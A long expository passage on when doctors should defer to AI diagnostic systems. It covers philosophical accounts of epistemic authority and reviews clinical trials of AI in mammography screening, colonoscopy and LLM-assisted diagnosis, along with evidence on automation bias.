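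Preemptionists reply that this counts the same evidence twice, because the authority has probably already taken the guarding into account. Jäger answers that "he has guarding" and "the authority believes he has appendicitis, partly because of the guarding" are different reasons. That is true, but different reasons can overlap, as guarding and rebound tenderness do. If a system has already given the guarding its proper weight, the doctor gains nothing by multiplying the odds by 4 again. Her own judgment adds support only to the extent that it draws on other evidence or is wrong in different cases.

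Dormandy gives much less weight to reasons against the authority's verdict. She thinks the housemates' illness loses its force as an objection if the source really is an authority, because the authority has presumably considered it. So when doctor and authority disagree, her advice is the same as Zagzebski's.

In *Epistemic Authority*, the preemptionists Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann try to explain why a person should set aside her own reasons when she learns an authority's verdict. They appeal to an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. A person who learns that her thermometer is broken has an undercutting defeater for its reading, although she has learned nothing about the temperature. Similarly, a person who learns what an authority believes typically has reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done so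 better than she could. She should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly.

The explanation does not apply when the authority never had the evidence. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and sees no comet. They accept that she may trust her eyes, but say the question has then left the astronomer's domain, because her method of answering it is at least as good as his. Jäger finds this odd, because by the same logic the astronomer would also lose his authority if she looked up and did see the comet. Jäger is probably right, but both sides agree on what she should believe.

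### When the doctor knows that she is right

Raz's argument assumes that the doctor can't tell which of her own verdicts are reliable. Suppose she partly can. A system is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%. She feels certain in a fifth of cases and is right in 98% of those, but she is right in only 75.5% of the rest. She could always adopt the system's verdict, or she could keep her own when she feels certain and adopt the system's otherwise. For 1,000 patients, the results are as follows.

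| Policy | Right in the 200 cases where she feels certain | Right in the other 800 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 196 | 604 | 80% |
| Always adopt the system's verdict | 180 | 720 | 90% |
| Keep her own when certain | 196 | 720 | 91.6% |
| The same, but she is right in only 85% of "certain" cases | 170 | 720 | 89% |
| Keep her own when certain, but the system is also right in 98% of those cases | 196 | 704 | 90% |

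A doctor who is worse than the system overall can therefore improve on it, by 16 patients in 1,000. Raz was wrong to claim that complete preemption is the *only* way for her to reach the authority's level. But if she is overconfident, and is right in only 85% of the cases where she feels certain, she does worse than if she had always deferred. Whether she should override the system depends on whether she is more accurate than it is in those cases, not on her overall accuracy.

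The example assumes that every verdict is simply right or wrong and that all mistakes are equally bad. It also assumes that the doctor decides whether she is certain before she sees the system's verdict, so the output can't make her more or less sure. In the third row, the system is right in 90% of cases whether she is certain or not. This probably overstates the benefit of her exception, because the cases in which she feels certain may be textbook ones that the system also gets right. The last row allows for this by making the system as accurate as she is when she feels certain, while keeping it right in 90% of all cases, and her exception then does not improve accuracy.

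A preemptionist could accept all this by saying, as Constantin and Grundmann do of the comet, that the system was never an authority for her in those 200 cases. Preemption and the total evidence view would then recommend the same policy. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the doctor does in fact know when she is right. To find out, she would have to write down her diagnosis and how sure she was before seeing each output, and later compare both with the final diagnosis, because feeling certain does not settle the question.

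The same numbers help to test Dormandy's argument about agreement. If the doctor's errors are independent of the system's and there are only two possible diagnoses, she and the system will agree in about 563 of the 800 cases in which she is not certain. They will be correct in 544 of those, or 96.5%. Her opinion is therefore useful even when she is unsure, because agreement raises the probability that the diagnosis is correct from 90% to 96.5%, enough to meet a 95% threshold for a dangerous treatment. If she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, however, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

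### Whether software can be an authority

All these philosophers had mainly people in mind. Zagzebski allowed that an authority might be an object, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Rico Hauswald, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dresden, goes further and analyzes epistemic authority in a way that includes some AI systems. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald starts from what people defer to and finds that they already defer to things that have no beliefs and give no testimony. This analysis does not commit him to preemption. His earlier article about human authorities, *Epistemic Deference* (2018), argued that deferring properly is an active and critical task, which conflicts with Zagzebski's thesis.

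Bell considers such redefinitions unhelpful. On the usual account, an authority passes on information through testimony, which requires an intention to communicate, and current AI systems presumably lack such intentions. Bell would keep the definitions and treat a system *as if* it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. It may fail with trust, for example. Jäger reports Arnon Keren's argument that a speaker who tells someone something invites her to trust him, and that trusting him means lowering her guard and setting her own reasons aside. If an LLM has no intentions, it can't issue such an invitation, so this argument for preemption doesn't apply to it.

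Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems don't have and intellectual abilities that they don't show. But they think a person who successfully makes a system part of her own work can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, any obligation to rely on superior judgment is an obligation to rely on the judgment of the doctor and the system together.

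The track-record argument survives this denial because it requires only accuracy, which a thermometer also has. The denial matters more for unusual patients. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that expertise includes the capacity to reach true answers to new questions, as well as a store of accurate information. A track record covers only questions that have already been asked. If the young man has a disease that hardly appeared in the test cases, the 90% figure is weak evidence about his diagnosis, whereas a doctor who understands how the abdomen works may still be able to reason her way to it. Researchers can test whether a particular system can do this too, but they have to use unusual cases.

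Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be what he and Hauswald call artificial epistemic authorities, but argues that preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with the authority's verdict, is riskier with them than with people. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The system may also give no sign of uncertainty that would warn them of an error. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons at all, whereas she could at least partly reconstruct a human specialist's reasons.

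Lange's alternative is a total evidence view. The user should normally defer to a system that has shown itself to be more reliable than she is, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

1. Domain mismatch. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. If researchers tested it on adults in emergency departments, its record doesn't cover a child in a general practice.
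2. Signs of unreliability. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, for instance if the system has repeatedly missed appendicitis in older patients.
3. A conflicting authority. A comparably reliable person or AI system reaches a different conclusion. An experienced radiologist who has read the man's scan might qualify.
4. Evidence the system lacked. The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. The doctor may have seen a scar on the young man's abdomen and learned that a surgeon removed his appendix years ago.

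Lange suggests that in the fourth situation the user can either enter the missing information and ask for a new assessment or weigh that information against the output herself. In the case of the scar, she might justifiably feel certain because her confidence comes from a particular fact and she can say why it matters.

Despite its name, Lange's account is close to preemption. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers and sets aside her own reading of the evidence that the system already had. Constantin and Grundmann would recommend much the same. Jäger reports that Grundmann also lets laypeople reject an authority on grounds that require no special expertise, such as disagreement among other authorities, a logical mistake, or a conflict with what is known in another field. In practice, a doctor would seldom notice a difference between the two accounts.

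Lange's fourth condition also needs a limit. A doctor who has examined a patient always knows something that nobody entered, so if any such detail were enough, she would never have to defer. Likelihood ratios provide a way to set the limit. Suppose that a verdict of appendicitis is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that the doctor's extra evidence does not overlap with what the system used. If the housemates' illness has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the probability to 82%, so appendicitis is still by far the most likely diagnosis. To bring the probability below 50%, she would need evidence more than nine times as common in patients without appendicitis as in patients with it. The scar easily meets that standard, but most details a doctor might notice would not.

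Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. Narrow imaging systems come closest, provided they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question unusual results. A general-purpose LLM is a harder case because it accepts questions about any patient, so a doctor may not be able to say where its validated domain ends.

### A track record or reasons

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they get from the patient's data to the output. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two positions on whether a doctor may rely on such a system anyway. On the validation view, the system need only have passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the explanation view, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the system produced this output.

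Defenders of validation point out that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Funer cites two examples from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors used aspirin for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of its mechanism, and their understanding of lithium is still little better. They rely on these drugs because of the results in patients who took them.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give this position a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can therefore be justified in believing the output of an algorithm she cannot inspect, provided that it is reliable and she has external evidence of this, such as systematic tests and its record of successes and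 failures. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes such evidence as a way around opacity, since it does not require anyone to reconstruct the algorithm's workings.

Holm quotes supporters of validation who want thorough tests in as many different populations as possible, with proof that patients do better and that marginalized groups are not disproportionately affected. The neural networks for appendicitis, whose near-perfect results came from a single set of patients, would not meet this demanding standard, and neither would an LLM that had only answered exam questions.

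Even good validation leaves what Funer calls an epistemic gap, because statistics describe groups and a particular patient may be an exception. Funer thinks doctors narrow the gap by using background knowledge to judge which general findings apply to their patient. Drug trials leave the same gap. Doctors still prescribe drugs whose average effect might not hold for a particular patient, but they look for reasons to think that patient is different. They can treat a validated AI verdict the same way.

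Explanations might help them find such reasons, but the ones available for opaque systems are often poor. A common kind is a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Holm points out that if the map shows a red patch on a lung scan, the doctor still doesn't know what about the patch mattered. She will tend to assume it was whatever she finds suspicious there, so the map may merely confirm her own opinion. Critics add that such explanations, like an LLM's printed reasons, need not match what the system actually did. Holm replies that scientists also learn from simplified models that are not strictly true, such as the ideal gas law. That is fair in principle, but scientists know how well the gas law fits real gases, and somebody would have to show how well an explanation of a diagnosis fits what the system did. Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations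 can even give users a false sense of justification.

Holm nevertheless favors the explanation view, mainly because of what doctors owe patients who share in a decision. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch give the example of an opaque system that recommends removing both of a woman's breasts. A doctor who knew only that the system was usually right could not properly discuss this with her. But Holm grants that the system's record may give the doctor good reason to think its output is correct, and that this may sometimes be enough to justify deferring to it. His argument is therefore largely compatible with computational reliabilism as an account of what the doctor should *believe*.

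An AI system's record of accuracy can't give a doctor understanding. Jäger describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a complex whole are connected, and suggests that it grows as a person appreciates how much weight each reason deserves. A doctor who relies on a system that was right in 999 cases out of 1,000 would, on most accounts, know that her patient had appendicitis. She might still have no idea why the diagnosis was appendicitis and not a kidney stone.

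If the operation cures the patient, it makes no difference to him whether his doctor understood the diagnosis or only knew that the system was reliable. It matters when something unexpected happens, such as the surgeon finding a normal appendix. A doctor who understood the diagnosis knows which findings she relied on and which alternatives she thought unlikely, so she knows where to look next. If she only knew that the system was reliable, she has learned that this was one of its rare errors and has to start again. She is also no better prepared for the next patient with the same kind of pain.

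Jäger bases an argument against preemption on understanding. Teachers usually want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than discard those reasons and adopt the teacher's conclusions. He calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority, after Socrates, who claimed to know little but improved other people's thinking with questions. A doctor could use an AI system similarly. If she read in its output that guarding and rebound tenderness are largely the same evidence, she could check the claim and correct her own estimate. She would then have learned something even if the system's diagnosis was wrong.

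### When the doctor and the system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three policies for a doctor whose conclusion differs from a system's output. She can defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor.

Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have an epistemic obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior AI system, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centered medicine. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about a possible skin cancer when both are about equally confident. They think deferring to the system seems reasonable, because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that doctors have evidence that systems lack, including how patients look and what they say about their illness.

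Laws and guidelines tend to protect a doctor's power to overrule an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for human overseers who can disregard or reverse the output of a high-risk system. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules don't say when a doctor should do this. Overruling can also do harm. They found little documentation of such cases in medicine, so they cite a 2015 roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerized safety system.

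Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor in charge must get a second opinion from another doctor if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which a doctor and an AI system cannot do as equals.

In the certainty example, with two possible diagnoses and unrelated errors, the doctor and the system would disagree about roughly 260 of the 1,000 patients, so the hospital would need that many second opinions under this rule. In 237 of these cases the first doctor was not certain, and the system is right in 74.5% of them. A second doctor who is as accurate as the first in such cases would choose correctly 75.5% of the time, which is hardly better than adopting the system's verdict. If the two doctors trained in the same way and read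 the same notes, they will share some mistakes, and the small gain may disappear.

A second doctor is more useful if he examines the patient himself, because he may find evidence that neither the first doctor nor the system had. The exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel value could also expose a mistake that would go unnoticed in a simple vote. Their rule makes most sense if the hospital treats the second opinion as a new examination rather than as a deciding vote.

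It also doesn't help when doctor and system agree and are both wrong. In the example, this happens with about 20 patients in 1,000, and nobody would recheck those cases. There would be more of them if the system had learned from doctors who make the same mistakes as this one. That possibility is awkward for Grote and Berens, who count the system's training on expert opinions in its favor. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that calls this problem "false confirmation".

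In their own hypothetical case, which is about treatment, a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient has a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease, and the guidelines don't give a definite answer. An AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr. Parker prefers to give no drug and watch the patient closely. A second opinion would take time that the patient might not have, and another doctor could recommend a third treatment.

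Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr. Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, using the output without either obeying or rejecting it. This is sensible if the output drew her attention to a risk she had underestimated. But a compromise isn't better just because it lies between two recommendations. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection against the clot. In diagnosis, compromise is often impossible, since there is no midpoint between the two diseases the young man might have. The disagreement may still be a good reason to order a scan.

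"Delegating Judgment to AI Systems" rejects any standard procedure for all disagreements and recommends that doctors first find out what a disagreement is about. This advice is practical because different disagreements call for different responses. If Dr. Parker knows something that PE-TER did not receive, she can enter it and see whether the recommendation changes. If she and PE-TER have the same evidence but differ over how likely the clot is to grow, their track records are relevant, and she should take seriously the possibility that PE-TER's is better. But if they differ over how bad a bleed would be compared with another clot, neither track record can settle it, and she has to ask the patient.

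## How doctors combine AI verdicts with their own

In theory, a doctor who keeps her own verdict when she feels certain, and otherwise adopts the AI system's, can do slightly better than either alone. Real doctors may not follow this rule, so researchers have compared doctors who have a working AI system with doctors who don't. Systems that mark suspicious spots on an image have helped doctors find more disease. LLMs that propose a diagnosis have helped less consistently, and in some experiments the LLM alone scored higher than doctors using it.

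### Reading mammograms

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a procedure that used an AI system called Transpara. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including old mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

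Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and whether they could see marks on suspicious areas:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The software also flagged the 1% of scans it rated riskiest. The researchers told the radiologists to recall the women with these scans for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

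A radiologist therefore still looked at every scan. She knew the risk score from the start, but she read the image once without the marks before switching them on. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) write in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they showed her the score to introduce a "beneficial bias", which in effect gave her a pretest probability. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, screening found cancer in about 8% of the women with that score and in fewer than 0.1% of the others. A faint shadow deserves much more suspicion in a woman with a score of 10 than in other women.

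With Transpara, the radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), while double reading found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The radiologists using Transpara recalled 83 more women but had only seven more false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the software had flagged as riskiest, so they did not get these results by simply following its ratings.

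Even if screening with AI support finds more cancers, having only one radiologist read most scans could let others through. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which are diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the procedure met that standard. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support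 in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases".

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of those cancers plus the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. The groups were alike at the start, yet the AI group ended up with 65 more diagnosed cancers. Doctors would probably have found some of these later without AI. Others may never have harmed the woman, and finding such cancers (overdiagnosis) raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

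The types of cancer found suggest that much of the gain was useful. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and detection of the mildest form of cancer confined to the milk ducts did not increase. If early detection explains the difference, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds. MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died.

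The trial also had no group in which Transpara decided alone. It therefore shows that radiologists with the system found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, but not that they did better than the system could have done by itself. The radiologists did contribute something, since there would have been 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110 if every woman with a score of 10 had returned for tests. But a stricter cut-off would have reduced that number, and the trial can't show how many cancers that cut-off would have missed.

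### Finding polyps

During a colonoscopy, the doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for polyps. Computer-aided detection software draws a green box on the live video around anything that resembles one. The doctor decides whether to remove the suspected polyp, and a laboratory examines any tissue she removes. The usual measure of her performance is her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one precancerous growth called an adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer.

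In *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centers to colonoscopy with or without an AI system called GI Genius. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the system and 40.4% without it. The additional adenomas were mostly less than a centimeter across. Doctors using the system took no longer and did not remove harmless tissue more often.

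A gain of 14 percentage points now looks unusually large. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pools seven randomized trials with 9,639 participants and finds that the system raised the detection rate by a relative 12%. For a doctor who normally finds adenomas in half of her patients, that is about six percentage points.

Trials at specialist centers may also overstate a device's benefit, since the doctors know they are being observed and tend to use it as intended. Earlier studies of ordinary practice generally found no benefit. The US Veterans Health Administration tested this on a much larger scale by installing GI Genius at 42 randomly selected facilities and comparing them with 97 others. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, analyzed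 more than 334,000 procedures from before and after the installation. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

With AI devices available, the adenoma detection rate rose by a similar amount at every level of skill, even among doctors who had already been finding adenomas in over 65% of patients, Jason Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. He had expected the devices to help weaker doctors most. The similar gains suggest that the software does more than make up for poor technique, since even a very good doctor can overlook a small polyp while looking at another part of the screen. The researchers did not know in which procedures doctors had switched the device on, so they measured the effect of having it available. The effect of using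 it every time could be larger.

The benefit to patients is less certain. In three of the pooled trials, GI Genius did not significantly change detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, though Dominitz cites other research that found an increase. The Veterans study had no data on polyp size and found no difference in cancer detection. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which patients who had AI-assisted colonoscopies developed interval colorectal cancer at nearly half the rate seen in earlier practice. That would be an impressive benefit, but other things may also have improved since then. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) mentions a large European trial that should provide better evidence because it will measure both new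 cancers and deaths.

In both mammography and colonoscopy, the system mainly directs the doctor's attention. A green box shows her where to look, and she can usually see within seconds whether it surrounds a polyp or a fold in the bowel, so a false alarm takes up little of her time. If an LLM suggests adrenal failure, she has nothing comparable to look at. She has to decide whether the suggestion explains the patient's symptoms better than her own does, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis.

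### LLMs and open-ended diagnosis

The best-known trial of LLM help with such diagnoses is already old. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know each physician's group awarded points for a good list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

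Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, it scored 92%, according to Sánchez. Physicians would apparently have done much better by copying its answers than by combining them with their own judgment.

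There are now other randomized trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning with an LLM, although Sánchez describes this one as the only one. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants from nine countries, most of them kidney specialists, made 556 assessments of complex cases, either unaided or with feedback from a more recent reasoning model. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial in which practicing Chinese physicians worked on rare diseases with a model built for the purpose. The LLM had a better chance of being useful in these trials than in Goh and colleagues' trial, because few doctors have seen many cases of a rare disease. But the trials are small. The rare-disease researchers calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group to detect a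 difference of 16 percentage points, so a trial of that size could easily miss a benefit of five points.

Results since Goh and colleagues have been more favorable, though not uniformly. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit for students, who have more to gain than experienced doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a benefit for 46 physicians who see skin conditions, but they also tended to accept the model's mistakes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* discusses an earlier trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

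How the LLM presents its advice may explain some of the variation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats in radiology. An LLM's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Overall, though, format had a large effect on accuracy. So when a trial finds no benefit, the advice may have been good but poorly presented.

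### Outperforming doctors on written cases

In a study led by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the comparison was mainly between doctors and a model working alone. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first released it as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and *Science* published it in April 2026. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* gives median scores on two sets of written cases, the first of which has six cases and the same scores for physicians as Goh and colleagues reported:

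| Who answered | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

The differences in the first column were not statistically significant in this analysis because there were so few cases. Still, physicians with GPT-4 were far behind the model alone on the first set and nearly matched it on the second, where they may have made almost full use of its help. They did not beat the model alone in either column, and the table has no row for physicians with o1-preview.

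The researchers also used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) proposed diagnoses at three points between each patient's arrival and admission. Two other attending physicians graded the answers without knowing whose they were (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). Across the study's experiments, o1-preview matched the doctors and often outperformed them, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The emergency patients' real records had the gaps and irrelevant details that case writers usually remove, so this test is much better evidence than a high exam score.

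As Smithsonian Magazine points out, the model in the study worked from written records alone. By the time it received a record, someone had already questioned the patient, examined him and decided what to write down. The two physicians worked from the same text, which made the comparison fair but meant they couldn't see how ill a patient looked or ask another question. A doctor who uses the model on the ward has to supply those observations herself, and the study doesn't show how good the model's diagnoses are when she leaves out an important one.

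A correct diagnosis is also only part of good care. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur said that a model might name the right disease but "also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm." Diagnostic accuracy does not show whether a model's threshold for recommending a scan or an operation is sensible. Nobody in the study received treatment because of the model's output, so the study could not show that patients recovered faster or suffered fewer complications. The researchers call for clinical trials to test for those benefits.

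These limits would apply to stronger models too. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o1-preview came out in 2024, and they would probably score higher on the same 76 records. But a higher score would not show what happens when a doctor uses them to treat patients.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Goh and colleagues found that physicians gained little from GPT-4, but did not establish why. The physicians may have distrusted its answers or asked it only narrow questions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not show overconfidence to be the cause.

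A radiology experiment came closer to an explanation because the AI system gave its advice as a number. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients and state how probable they thought each possible disease was. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

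The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when the predictions were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The system had only the image, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked, and together they should have been able to do better than either alone.

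To see what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayesian updating, the rule for combining odds and likelihood ratios that the appendicitis example used. Here, the likelihood ratio of the system's prediction has to take account of what the radiologist has already seen:

odds after both = odds after her own reading × likelihood ratio of the prediction, given her reading

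The radiologists departed from this rule in two ways. They gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also did the double counting that preemptionists warn about, by treating the prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. An AI system also predicts pneumonia. Across all patients, a prediction like this has a likelihood ratio of 6. But the system probably based its prediction on the same shadow, so the ratio is lower among patients in whom she has already seen one. Say it is 2. She should then end up with odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If she treats the prediction as independent of her own reading, she gets odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

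Underweighting can be written as an exponent below 1 on the likelihood ratio. An exponent of 0.5 shrinks a ratio of 6 to about 2.4. The table shows what happens when she makes one or both mistakes. In the last column, the system has detected something she overlooked, so its prediction really is independent evidence.

| How she uses the prediction | Both reacted to the same shadow | The system found something new |
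|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 67% | 86% |
| As independent, with full weight | 86% | 86% |
| As independent, with half weight | 71% | 71% |

If a doctor gives an AI system's prediction too little weight and also neglects its overlap with her own information, the two mistakes nearly cancel out when she and the system rely on the same evidence. When the prediction reflects something she hasn't seen, there is no overlap to neglect, so she underweights the prediction when it could add the most to what she knows.

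Telling radiologists to trust the system more would therefore not be enough. In the example, it would correct the last column and make the middle one worse. She would need to know which predictions rest on evidence that she has already counted, and a bare probability doesn't tell her. (Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the system than to both.)

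The results may not carry over to LLMs. A doctor can ask an LLM which findings it used, and the answer, if accurate, may help her notice an overlap. The answer may also persuade her more than a number would.

### When a combination beats its better member

The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports that, on average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

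People and an AI system together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the system. If so, a doctor benefits most from an AI system in fields where she already outperforms it.

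Combining people with AI reduced performance mainly when people had to choose between given options, and worked better when they had to create something, such as a text. Diagnosis has elements of both, since a doctor first has to think of possible diseases and then choose one. Many of the experiments used laypeople and outdated systems, so the average result is a poor guide to how well a specialist would do with a current model.

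If a patient would otherwise see a doctor without AI, the patient is better off if adding AI improves the doctor's accuracy, even if the system alone would have scored higher. The Swedish women screened with AI in MASAI would otherwise have had two radiologists read their mammograms, and more of them had cancers found than women screened that way. The comparison with the system alone matters to a hospital considering whether to leave some decisions to it entirely. As systems improve, doctors who keep giving too little weight to their verdicts will fall further behind them, even as the doctors' own results get better.

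## Why wrong AI verdicts get past the doctors who check them

Hospitals that let doctors use an AI system usually expect them to catch its mistakes. Doctors often miss them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny or to miss what the system fails to flag. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. A doctor makes an error of commission if she sends the young man with appendicitis home because an LLM diagnosed gastroenteritis, and a radiologist makes an error of omission if she misses a cancer that mammography software left unmarked.

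The same article lists heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system as things that make automation bias more likely. An emergency department has most of these on an ordinary night. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

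### Checking a verdict means judging the case again

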